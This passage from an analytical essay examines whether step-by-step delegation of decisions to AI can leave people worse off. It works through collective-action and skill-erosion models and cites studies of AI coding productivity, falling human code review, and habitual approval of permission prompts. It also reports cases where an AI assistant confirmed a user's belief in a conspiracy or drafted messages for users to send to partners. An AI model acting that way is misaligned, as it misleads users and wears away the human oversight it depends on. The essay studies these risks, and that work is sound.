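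Disenfranchisement matters partly because human influence is a safeguard. Bales points out that people who care about humanity's survival make many of today's important decisions, and that we would lose this protection if AI systems without such concern took over. But a safeguard is valuable only for what it protects. In the delegation sequence, each world includes its whole future, so the welfare in W20 is certain to last. If control matters only as a safeguard, people in W20 have lost nothing they need, and W20 is better than W0. Counting the lost safeguard against W20 as well would count the same danger twice.

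Readers can test this by asking themselves whether W20 would still be worse if its people were guaranteed to live wonderfully well forever. Those who say no should give up the endpoint judgment. They may have been imagining a riskier world, where the comfort could end and nobody could do anything about it, which is a natural mistake because no real society could offer such a guarantee. Those who say yes value control for its own sake, perhaps because they think people should decide for themselves how to live together, and their judgment can't be dismissed as a failure to grasp large numbers.

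For those who value control only as a safeguard, the case for real delegation depends on how large the gains are and how likely they are to last. Suppose the welfare figures are forecasts, and a failure means a welfare of 0. Even if W20 had a 99% chance of failing, its expected welfare would be over 10,000, compared with 1 in W0. That figure is so large because of the invented doublings. If the gains leveled off at a welfare of 3 instead, any chance of failure above two thirds would make W20 worse than W0, and a smaller chance would be enough if failure meant great suffering.

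## How can every step look better and the outcome be worse if "better than" is transitive?

The puzzle about W0 to W20 arises only for someone who weighs every relevant factor at every step, which people who hand decisions to AI rarely do. They may approve a step because it is better for them, or better for the next few years. A series of such steps can end badly even if "better than" is transitive. This can happen when some of the harm falls on others, when people lose skills they no longer use, or when their standards change along the way.

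### When others bear part of the cost

In a hypothetical example, ten hospitals each decide whether to let AI read their scans. A hospital that delegates saves money but stops training specialists, which shrinks the pool that all ten recruit from. With made-up numbers, a hospital gains 3 by delegating, but its decision also causes a loss of 1 to every hospital, including itself.

| Delegations so far | A hospital that has delegated | A hospital that hasn't | Total for all ten |
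|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | −1 | −7 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | −14 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −21 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | −6 | −9 | −63 |
| 10 | −7 | – | −70 |

Whatever the others do, a hospital is 2 points better off if it delegates than if it doesn't. Even the last one to delegate moves from −9 to −7. But each delegation lowers the hospitals' combined total by 7 points, and after all ten have delegated, each hospital stands at −7 instead of 0. So each step is better for the hospital that takes it, but no step is better all things considered if a point counts the same whichever hospital gets it.

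This case doesn't violate transitivity, because no hospital ranks all ten steps as improvements. The first hospital to delegate goes from 0 to 2 points, then loses a point each time another hospital follows, until it reaches −7. By its own ranking, the first step was an improvement and the other nine made things worse. The series looks like ten improvements in a row only because we judge each step by a different hospital's ranking.

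Social scientists call this a collective action problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern in AI safety, where companies invest too little even if they all recognize the benefits, because each can rely on the efforts of the others. Strong security also gives a company only limited protection if its competitors release vulnerable systems. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues say about competition follows the same pattern.

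The hospitals know what they are losing, but a person could also lose influence without any visible harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations on simple grids, in which an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander acts nearby. The assistant can reduce the bystander's influence over what happens next, although nobody intends this. Measures that look only at outcomes may miss the loss. Whether the loss happens depends on how the assistant behaves, which suggests that better design could prevent some of it. The grids are far simpler than a hospital system, so they show that such losses are possible but not how common they are.

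### Could AI advisers help?

If the hospitals could agree to hold back, they would all be better off. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier hopes that AI will make such agreements much easier. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap. In practice, it is expensive to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the agreement. Krier imagines that each person has an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them with millions of other agents.

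In the hospital example, either a bargain or a compensation rule would prevent delegation. A hospital gains 2 by delegating, while the other nine lose 1 each. If each of the nine paid it 0.3 not to delegate, it would get 2.7 instead of 2, and they would lose 0.3 each instead of 1. If the law instead required a hospital that delegates to compensate the rest, the hospital would owe 9 for a gain of 2, so it would keep its specialists.

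Krier thinks agents could also solve the problem of organizing. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. To stop residents from holding out for absurd sums, he suggests having each state a minimum privately and paying them all a common price, so that exaggerating only risks losing the deal. Obadia (2026), in a research program thesis for the British funding agency ARIA, also imagines AI agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify cheaply.

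In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson gives different reasons for optimism. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and the leaders will deal with one another repeatedly. In repeated dealings, each side can cooperate for as long as the others do. A hospital tempted by a gain of 2 might hold back if it expected the other nine to follow and leave it at −7. But this threat deters the hospital only if the others would notice, and it may be hard to see from outside how much a hospital relies on AI. Davidson also assumes that the leaders have truthful AI advisers.

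Skeptics doubt that smarter advisers would make these problems easier, because everyone else's advisers would be smarter too. Suppose several states in an arms race all have brilliant AI diplomats. The diplomats might find a settlement, but they might also compete to make threats they can't take back. A state with a weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated deal because it fears the small print will later take away its power.

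*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that AI agents can produce bad results as a group even when each behaves as it should. It cites studies of interacting agents but acknowledges that they use different notions of alignment and that none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. So the studies can't show how perfectly faithful advisers would behave.

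Easier bargaining would help most where people don't know whom they are harming or can't afford to negotiate. In the hospital example, everyone already knows the numbers, but they have no way to stop a hospital from taking the money and delegating anyway. Krier suggests automated escrow and reputation systems, which could work between hospitals. He concedes that political power poses a harder problem, because those who have it can't credibly promise not to exploit it.

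*The Coasean Singularity*, an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, predicts that firms will design AI advisers and make money from them, and that users will weigh the quality of the advisers' decisions against the effort saved. Someone who uses an AI negotiator to protect their influence has also delegated one more decision to AI.

### When delegation changes skill

In the hospital example, most of the harm falls on others. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) shows how delegation could go wrong for one person with no competitors. Its theoretical model, described in the paper as "intentionally stylized", is meant to explain a pattern reported in several experiments, in which people perform better with AI but worse once they have to work without it.

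A learner faces a long series of similar tasks, does some of them alone and delegates the rest. The model uses three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- *s* is the learner's skill, where 1 is perfect.
- *p* is the delegation level, meaning the share of tasks the learner gives to AI.
- *a* is the AI's skill, which stays fixed.

The loss on a task measures how far the work falls short of perfect. It is (1 − s)² if the learner does the task and (1 − a)² if the AI does. The average loss is therefore:

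(1 − p)(1 − s)² + p(1 − a)²

Skill and delegation then change over time according to two equations:

Rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

Rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) is what the learner gains from practice, which is larger when they do more tasks themselves and have more left to learn. Δps is what they lose through disuse, where Δ sets how fast unused skill fades. In the second equation, the learner compares their own loss with the AI's and delegates more if the AI does better and less if it does worse. κ sets how quickly they adjust. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

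If the learner always delegated the same share of tasks, skill would settle at a single level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). Without AI, this level is 1. With Huang and Vishnoi's default value of 2 for Δ, someone who always delegated 30% of tasks would end up with a skill of about 0.54.

When delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes: the learner has full skill and delegates nothing, or has no skill and delegates everything. Each outcome reinforces itself, because learners with less skill have more reason to delegate, and those who delegate more get less practice.

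A saddle point lies between the two, where the learner's skill equals the AI's and practice exactly balances disuse. From there, a small change can lead to either outcome. If the AI's skill is 0.5, the saddle point is at a learner skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of one third. Learners who start above a curve through this point, with more delegation, end up with no skill, and those who start below it end up with full skill. The curve never slopes downward, so beginners can delegate the least without ending up with no skill.

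### Better than before, but worse than without AI

Suppose the learner starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. These are Huang and Vishnoi's default settings, along with a κ of 3. Without AI, the loss would be 0.6² = 0.36. With AI, it immediately falls to 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.327.

By Huang and Vishnoi's approximation, the dividing curve lies at a delegation level of about 0.24 for this skill. The learner starts above that level, so they are on the way to losing their skill. If they had delegated only 20% at the start, they would have ended up with full skill.

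Solving the equations numerically gives the following paths, with time in the model's arbitrary units:

| Time | Skill with AI | Delegation | Loss with AI | Skill without AI | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.11 | over 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
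| Long run | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The learner's skill improves at first because they still do most of the tasks themselves. But it improves more slowly than it would without AI, and the performance advantage is gone after about a quarter of a unit of time.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that such a reversal always occurs if the learner starts out less skilled than the AI and delegates at least some tasks. After a certain time, the loss with AI is always higher than it would have been without it, and this time comes no later than when a learner without AI would have caught up with the AI. Learners who end up with full skill also fall behind, but their gap eventually closes.

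The final loss of 0.25 is lower than the initial 0.36. In this example, the learner never does worse than on the first day, so they could truthfully say at any time that AI had improved their work. The outcome is worse only than that of the path they didn't take, on which the loss tends to 0.

Delegating was better in the short run, and the learner now does better than at the start, but delegating was not better than practicing once we count the later years. Each further delegation also looks right when the learner makes it. At time 5, for instance, the learner would have a loss of 0.43 on a task they did alone, against 0.25 for the AI. They are right to delegate given the skill they have left, but they have so little left because they delegated before. This is all consistent with transitivity, since we can rank all these outcomes by a single number.

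As the AI's skill rises, the dividing curve moves down, and more learners end up with no skill. Any learner who starts with less than perfect skill and delegates at all would end up with none if the AI were skilled enough. A more skilled AI can also seem to help for much longer, so the warning comes later.

The learner's path can also change if they judge delegation differently. Huang and Vishnoi consider learners who add a penalty to every delegated task because they care about keeping their skill. In the example, a penalty of 0.11 would cancel the AI's initial advantage, since 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36. The saddle point would move to a skill of 0.4 and a delegation level of about 0.43. The learner, who starts at 0.3, would be below the curve and reach full skill.

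Huang and Vishnoi tested several changes to the model, mostly by simulation. If learners also gain skill by studying the AI's work, the worse outcome still exists, but with skill above zero. Both outcomes also remained when the learner's comparison with the AI was noisy. Huang and Vishnoi describe how researchers could estimate the dividing curve from real data and check whether people on opposite sides of it move further apart, but they illustrate the method only with synthetic data.

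A bigger limitation is that the model assumes practice alone eventually makes every learner perfect. If the learner's skill could never exceed 0.45, their loss without AI would never fall below about 0.30, which is worse than the loss of 0.25 in the outcome with no skill. The model's argument from performance therefore fails for tasks that AI does better than any person ever could. People might still want to keep the skill so they can check the AI's work or take the task back, but the model doesn't include these reasons.

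The model describes a single learner. For institutions that get out of practice, the simulations in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* put the point of no return 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. The scenario is speculative, so these figures are no guide to real timing.

### When people's standards change

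So far, the measure of success has stayed the same, but it may change if people get used to having less control. Suppose the people in each of the invented worlds W0 to W20 accept any world where control is at most 10 points below the level they grew up with. Among acceptable worlds, they prefer the one with the most welfare. They rank all other worlds below the acceptable ones, and the less control a world has, the lower they rank it. This rule, like the figures for the worlds, is illustrative.

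| People who grew up in | Least control they accept | Next step | World they rank highest | Better of W0 and W20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W0 | 90 | approve | W2 | W0 |
| W5 | 65 | approve | W7 | W0 |
| W10 | 40 | approve | W12 | W0 |
| W17 | 5 | approve | W19 | W0 |
| W18 | 0 | approve | W20 | W20 |
| W20 | 0 | – | W20 | W20 |

The people in each world approve the next step, so society goes all the way to W20. Yet everyone in W0 through W17 thinks W20 is worse than W0. Only people in the last three worlds prefer W20 to W0.

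Each group's ranking is transitive. By the standards of W0, the first two steps are improvements and the other 18 make things worse. By the standards of W20, all 20 steps are improvements, so W20 is the best world. No single standard makes every step an improvement and the outcome worse than the start.

If people's preferences depend on how they live, they may prefer A once they are used to A, and B once they are used to B, so it is unclear which is really better. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this problem to measuring a table with a ruler that changes length with the table.

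He thinks we can still speak of progress if preferences are "adaptive", meaning that people tend to resist change but, once it has happened, adapt and resist changing back. His *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) presents theorems about chains of changes, each of which people prefer by the standards they have when they make it. The theorems show that such chains never lead back to where they started if, and only if, preferences are adaptive.

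The people in the table fit this description. Nobody in W20 wants to go back, so their choices don't form a loop. But the result only rules out loops, so it doesn't protect the people in W0 from drifting in one direction into a future they would hate.

Von Weizsäcker welcomes some changes that most people would reject beforehand and approve afterwards. For example, an entrepreneur might introduce a product nobody wanted, and customers might come to like it. He argues that a society that always followed the majority would miss such changes and stagnate. He also recognizes that where people end up may depend on their initial preferences, so they may settle for something better than the nearby alternatives but worse than a more distant one.

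Later approval can be good evidence that a change was an improvement. Someone who dreads retirement and then loves it has probably learned something. Approval of delegation is harder to trust, because delegation may weaken people's ability to judge what they have lost. Delegation may also be impossible to reverse. The people in W20 can't change anything of consequence, unlike customers who tire of a product and stop buying it.

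Davidson describes how standards might shift in a scenario that he finds fairly unlikely but makes as convincing as he can. People who profit from handing control to AI want to feel that they are doing the right thing, so they adopt beliefs that justify it. They may say that they don't care what happens in 20 years, or stop wanting AI systems that tell them the truth about it. Meanwhile, people who object start fewer AI companies and use AI less, so they lose influence. The prevailing standard could therefore change even if no objector changed their mind.

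This also limits what AI advisers could do. Krier wants each agent to follow its user's values as they evolve. If people gradually cared less about control, a perfectly faithful agent would each year ask a lower price for giving it up.

### Is it a real cycle?

Suppose a tax office hands one more kind of decision to AI every year. The staff call each change an improvement, but after 20 years they say the old office was better. A few questions would help show whether their judgments form a real betterness cycle.

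1. **Does each change still come out ahead when we count everyone it affects?** The office may have saved money by leaving taxpayers to find and correct its mistakes. Then the changes were better for the office, and perhaps for nobody else.
2. **What are the staff comparing each change with?** If they mean that the office now works better than it did the year before, it could still work worse than it would have if they had kept practicing.
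3. **Have they counted the later years?** A change that makes the next one hard to refuse has costs that won't appear in the first year's results.
4. **Did the same people judge by the same standards throughout?** The staff who approved the latest changes may have joined long after the first ones. Even someone who was there all along may have stopped caring about things that mattered to them at the start.

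If the answers reveal a gap, we can explain the staff's disappointment without giving up transitivity. We have an apparent betterness cycle only if one person judges both that every change made things better and that the old office was best, using the same standards throughout and counting everyone affected and all the later years. The sequence from W0 to W20 meets these conditions only because we stipulated them.

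## What do measurements of delegation to AI show?

Whether a step of delegation made things better depends partly on how much people gained and how much control they lost. Researchers have measured some of these gains and losses, mostly in software development, where the use of AI has advanced furthest and every change to a program leaves a record.

### Twice the code, less human review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before anyone merges it into the code.

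The company attributed almost none of its pull requests to AI at the start and about 90% by the end, so its records cover something like a real delegation sequence.

| | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

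AI accounted for only part of the increase in output. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how much their coworkers' output changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came at once and the rest came as developers used the tools more. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Depending on the method, estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%.

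This is an improvement in one respect, the number of pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues say none of their checks shows what the extra code was worth. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, so what was better for the company may not have been better for all its developers.

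The fall in human review looks like a loss of control, because reviewers can stop a change before it takes effect. However, the company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that such measures miss many defects and reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain.

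People at the company reviewed a smaller share of all pull requests because the number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. A developer's AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as that developer's other pull requests in the same month.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares human review across 224 organizations. The review rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for others. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests a few very active people account for it. The review rate for the other pull requests stayed at about 80%, unlike at the company He and colleagues studied. However, reviewers' comments on them became sparser.

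### Does more code mean more useful software?

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for developers who use all three kinds of tool in the study: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

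| What developers produce | Output as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 |

Delegating coding to AI has greatly increased the number of lines of code written but only moderately increased the number of releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. Before code is useful, people must review it, combine it with other changes and prepare it for release, and AI has sped up these stages much less than writing code.

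They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one makes up for very little of the other. A simple version of their model shows how strict this limit is. Suppose that one stage of production combines code and human effort with equal weight (an illustrative assumption), and that both start at 1:

output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

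If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by about 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further.

Real gains may therefore level off much sooner than the invented ones in W0 to W20 if people keep doing the later stages. But those people then hold the company back, which gives it a reason to hand over the next stage too. The company in He and colleagues' study responded this way when it moved much of its review to AI.

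Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one of the four. People's total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. Total use comes closer than the number of new apps to measuring whether anyone besides the developers is better off. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

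Other estimates of the gain are much smaller. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognize AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

### Can people tell whether AI is helping them?

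Comparing developers who adopt AI with those who don't may mislead if the two groups differ in other ways. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by running a randomized experiment at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They report it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

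The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The experiment measured only whether AI made the developers faster, and they misjudged this about their own work, even in hindsight. So a person can sincerely report that a step was an improvement when it wasn't, even in the respect they had in mind. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the slowdown itself to other settings or later models. The developers mostly used tools from the first half of 2025, on large projects they already knew very well.

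In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with 57 developers and newer tools (METR 2026). For the ten who had taken part before, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

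METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Under assumptions chosen to favor high speedups, it estimates a speedup of 20%, compared with 6% for METR's data as a whole.

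People's reluctance to give up AI is some evidence that they find it valuable, but it also makes that value harder to check. To find out whether life with AI is better than life without it, researchers need people who will still do the work unaided, and they become harder to find as people delegate more.

Speed is also a poor guide to value. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week, although the display hardly matters to the project. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value of their work without AI.

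The survey defines value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". This is close to what is better for whoever delegates, and it leaves out harm to anyone else. METR doubts that the answers are accurate, partly because only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who know about the earlier experiment, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR was able to inspect published work by two of the seven people who reported the largest gains, and it concluded that both were overstating them.

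### What happens to skill without AI?

Huang and Vishnoi, who model how delegation can improve performance now while eroding skill, cite studies of writing, programming and mathematics. They report that people in these studies performed better or got more done with AI, but remembered less, had more trouble applying what they had learned to other tasks, or did worse on a later test without AI.

The conclusions differ in scope. The title of a 2025 study of high school mathematics by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, leaves open the possibility that a more careful design could avoid the harm. Grace Liu and colleagues (2026) chose a broader title, *AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance*. Huang and Vishnoi add that the effects vary by user.

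These studies measure both what is better in the short run and what is better for later skill. As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, students may end up less skilled than they would have been without AI and still know more than they did before the lesson. A lower score also doesn't show how much the skill matters or whether students could easily regain it.

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with AI assistants, counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need the skill to see their situation accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. In its example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered, because they can still get where they want to go with a satellite navigation device. Losing the ability to check an AI's work is more likely to count as disempowering, because without it people can't tell when they should object.

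A related worry is that code written with AI's help is harder for other developers to work on later. A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026) found no sign of this. The experiment tested the code, though, and not what the developers who wrote it could still do without AI.

### How much do people hand over?

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The figures measure how much work people delegated to Claude, not whether the research improved or how often supervisors overruled Claude.

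Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. By default, the tool used to ask for permission before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval. According to a jc-aiwiki summary of an Anthropic study, use of automatic approval was about 20% among new users and over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions.

Although experienced users seem to give up control, they interrupt Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people who have used it for around ten sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this as a change in how people supervise. They stop checking each action and step in when something looks wrong. This could be better supervision, since nobody can pay close attention to hundreds of routine requests, but it works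 only if people notice the problem in time. The figures also compare newcomers with people who kept using the tool, and those who disliked handing over control may have left.

Asking people for permission may not give them much control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. It says most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, but also suggests that approval had become a habit. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding some requests that users should refuse and counting how many they approve.

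Anthropic used the 97% figure to argue for a new default, "auto mode", which lets Claude work for longer without interruption. The company says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic sells the product it is evaluating, and customers who turn on auto mode may already have been more productive.

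Even so, the argument shows how a transfer of control can come to look harmless. If people approve nearly every request out of habit, they seem to lose almost nothing when the requests stop. Someone who compares the new default only with that habit will find little to object to. But people may have lost more earlier, when they stopped reading the requests, a change nobody had to approve.

### Do people approve of exchanges that could disempower them?

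*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each one for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, let the AI make moral judgments for them, or hand it decisions that should express their own values. In a check against human ratings on a four-level scale, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level.

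Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that people were conspiring against them, or wrote complete messages for the user to send to a partner.

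To see how users felt about such exchanges, the study used a different set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe level of risk than to the average conversation.

A thumbs up records that the exchange seemed good to the user at that moment. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But most of those who had acted on false beliefs still held them, so later approval wouldn't have been a reliable test either.

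The ratings don't prove that users were wrong to be pleased. The study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. A person who asks for a decision may really want someone else to make it, and according to the study, its finding could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

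Still, developers use human ratings to train assistants, so if people give higher ratings to an assistant that makes decisions for them, training could make it do so more often. In a test on artificial prompts, even a scoring model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

### Could a study find a betterness cycle?

None of these studies measured anyone's all-things-considered judgment or included an endpoint like W20, where people have no control left. Even at the company where AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests, managers could cancel the tools or bring back human review. The share of work AI does is therefore a poor measure of how much control people have lost.

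The studies also could not have detected a cycle. In METR's survey, for example, the median respondent said that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Each answer compares work at one date with work without AI. Because the answers are numbers on a single scale, they put the three dates in a transitive order, regardless of how the respondent would have compared the dates two at a time.

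To look for a cycle, researchers would have to ask the same people to compare each stage of delegation with the one before it, and then the last stage directly with the first. The answers would also have to pass the four checks from the tax-office example. If they still formed a cycle, we would know that people judge delegation this way, but not whether their judgments were right. Tversky's experiment with gambles likewise did not settle which gamble was best.

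Measurements can count against a supposed cycle more easily than they can establish one. If an experiment shows that a step everyone approved brought no gain and reduced control, that step was not an improvement, so the steps do not form a cycle of improvements.
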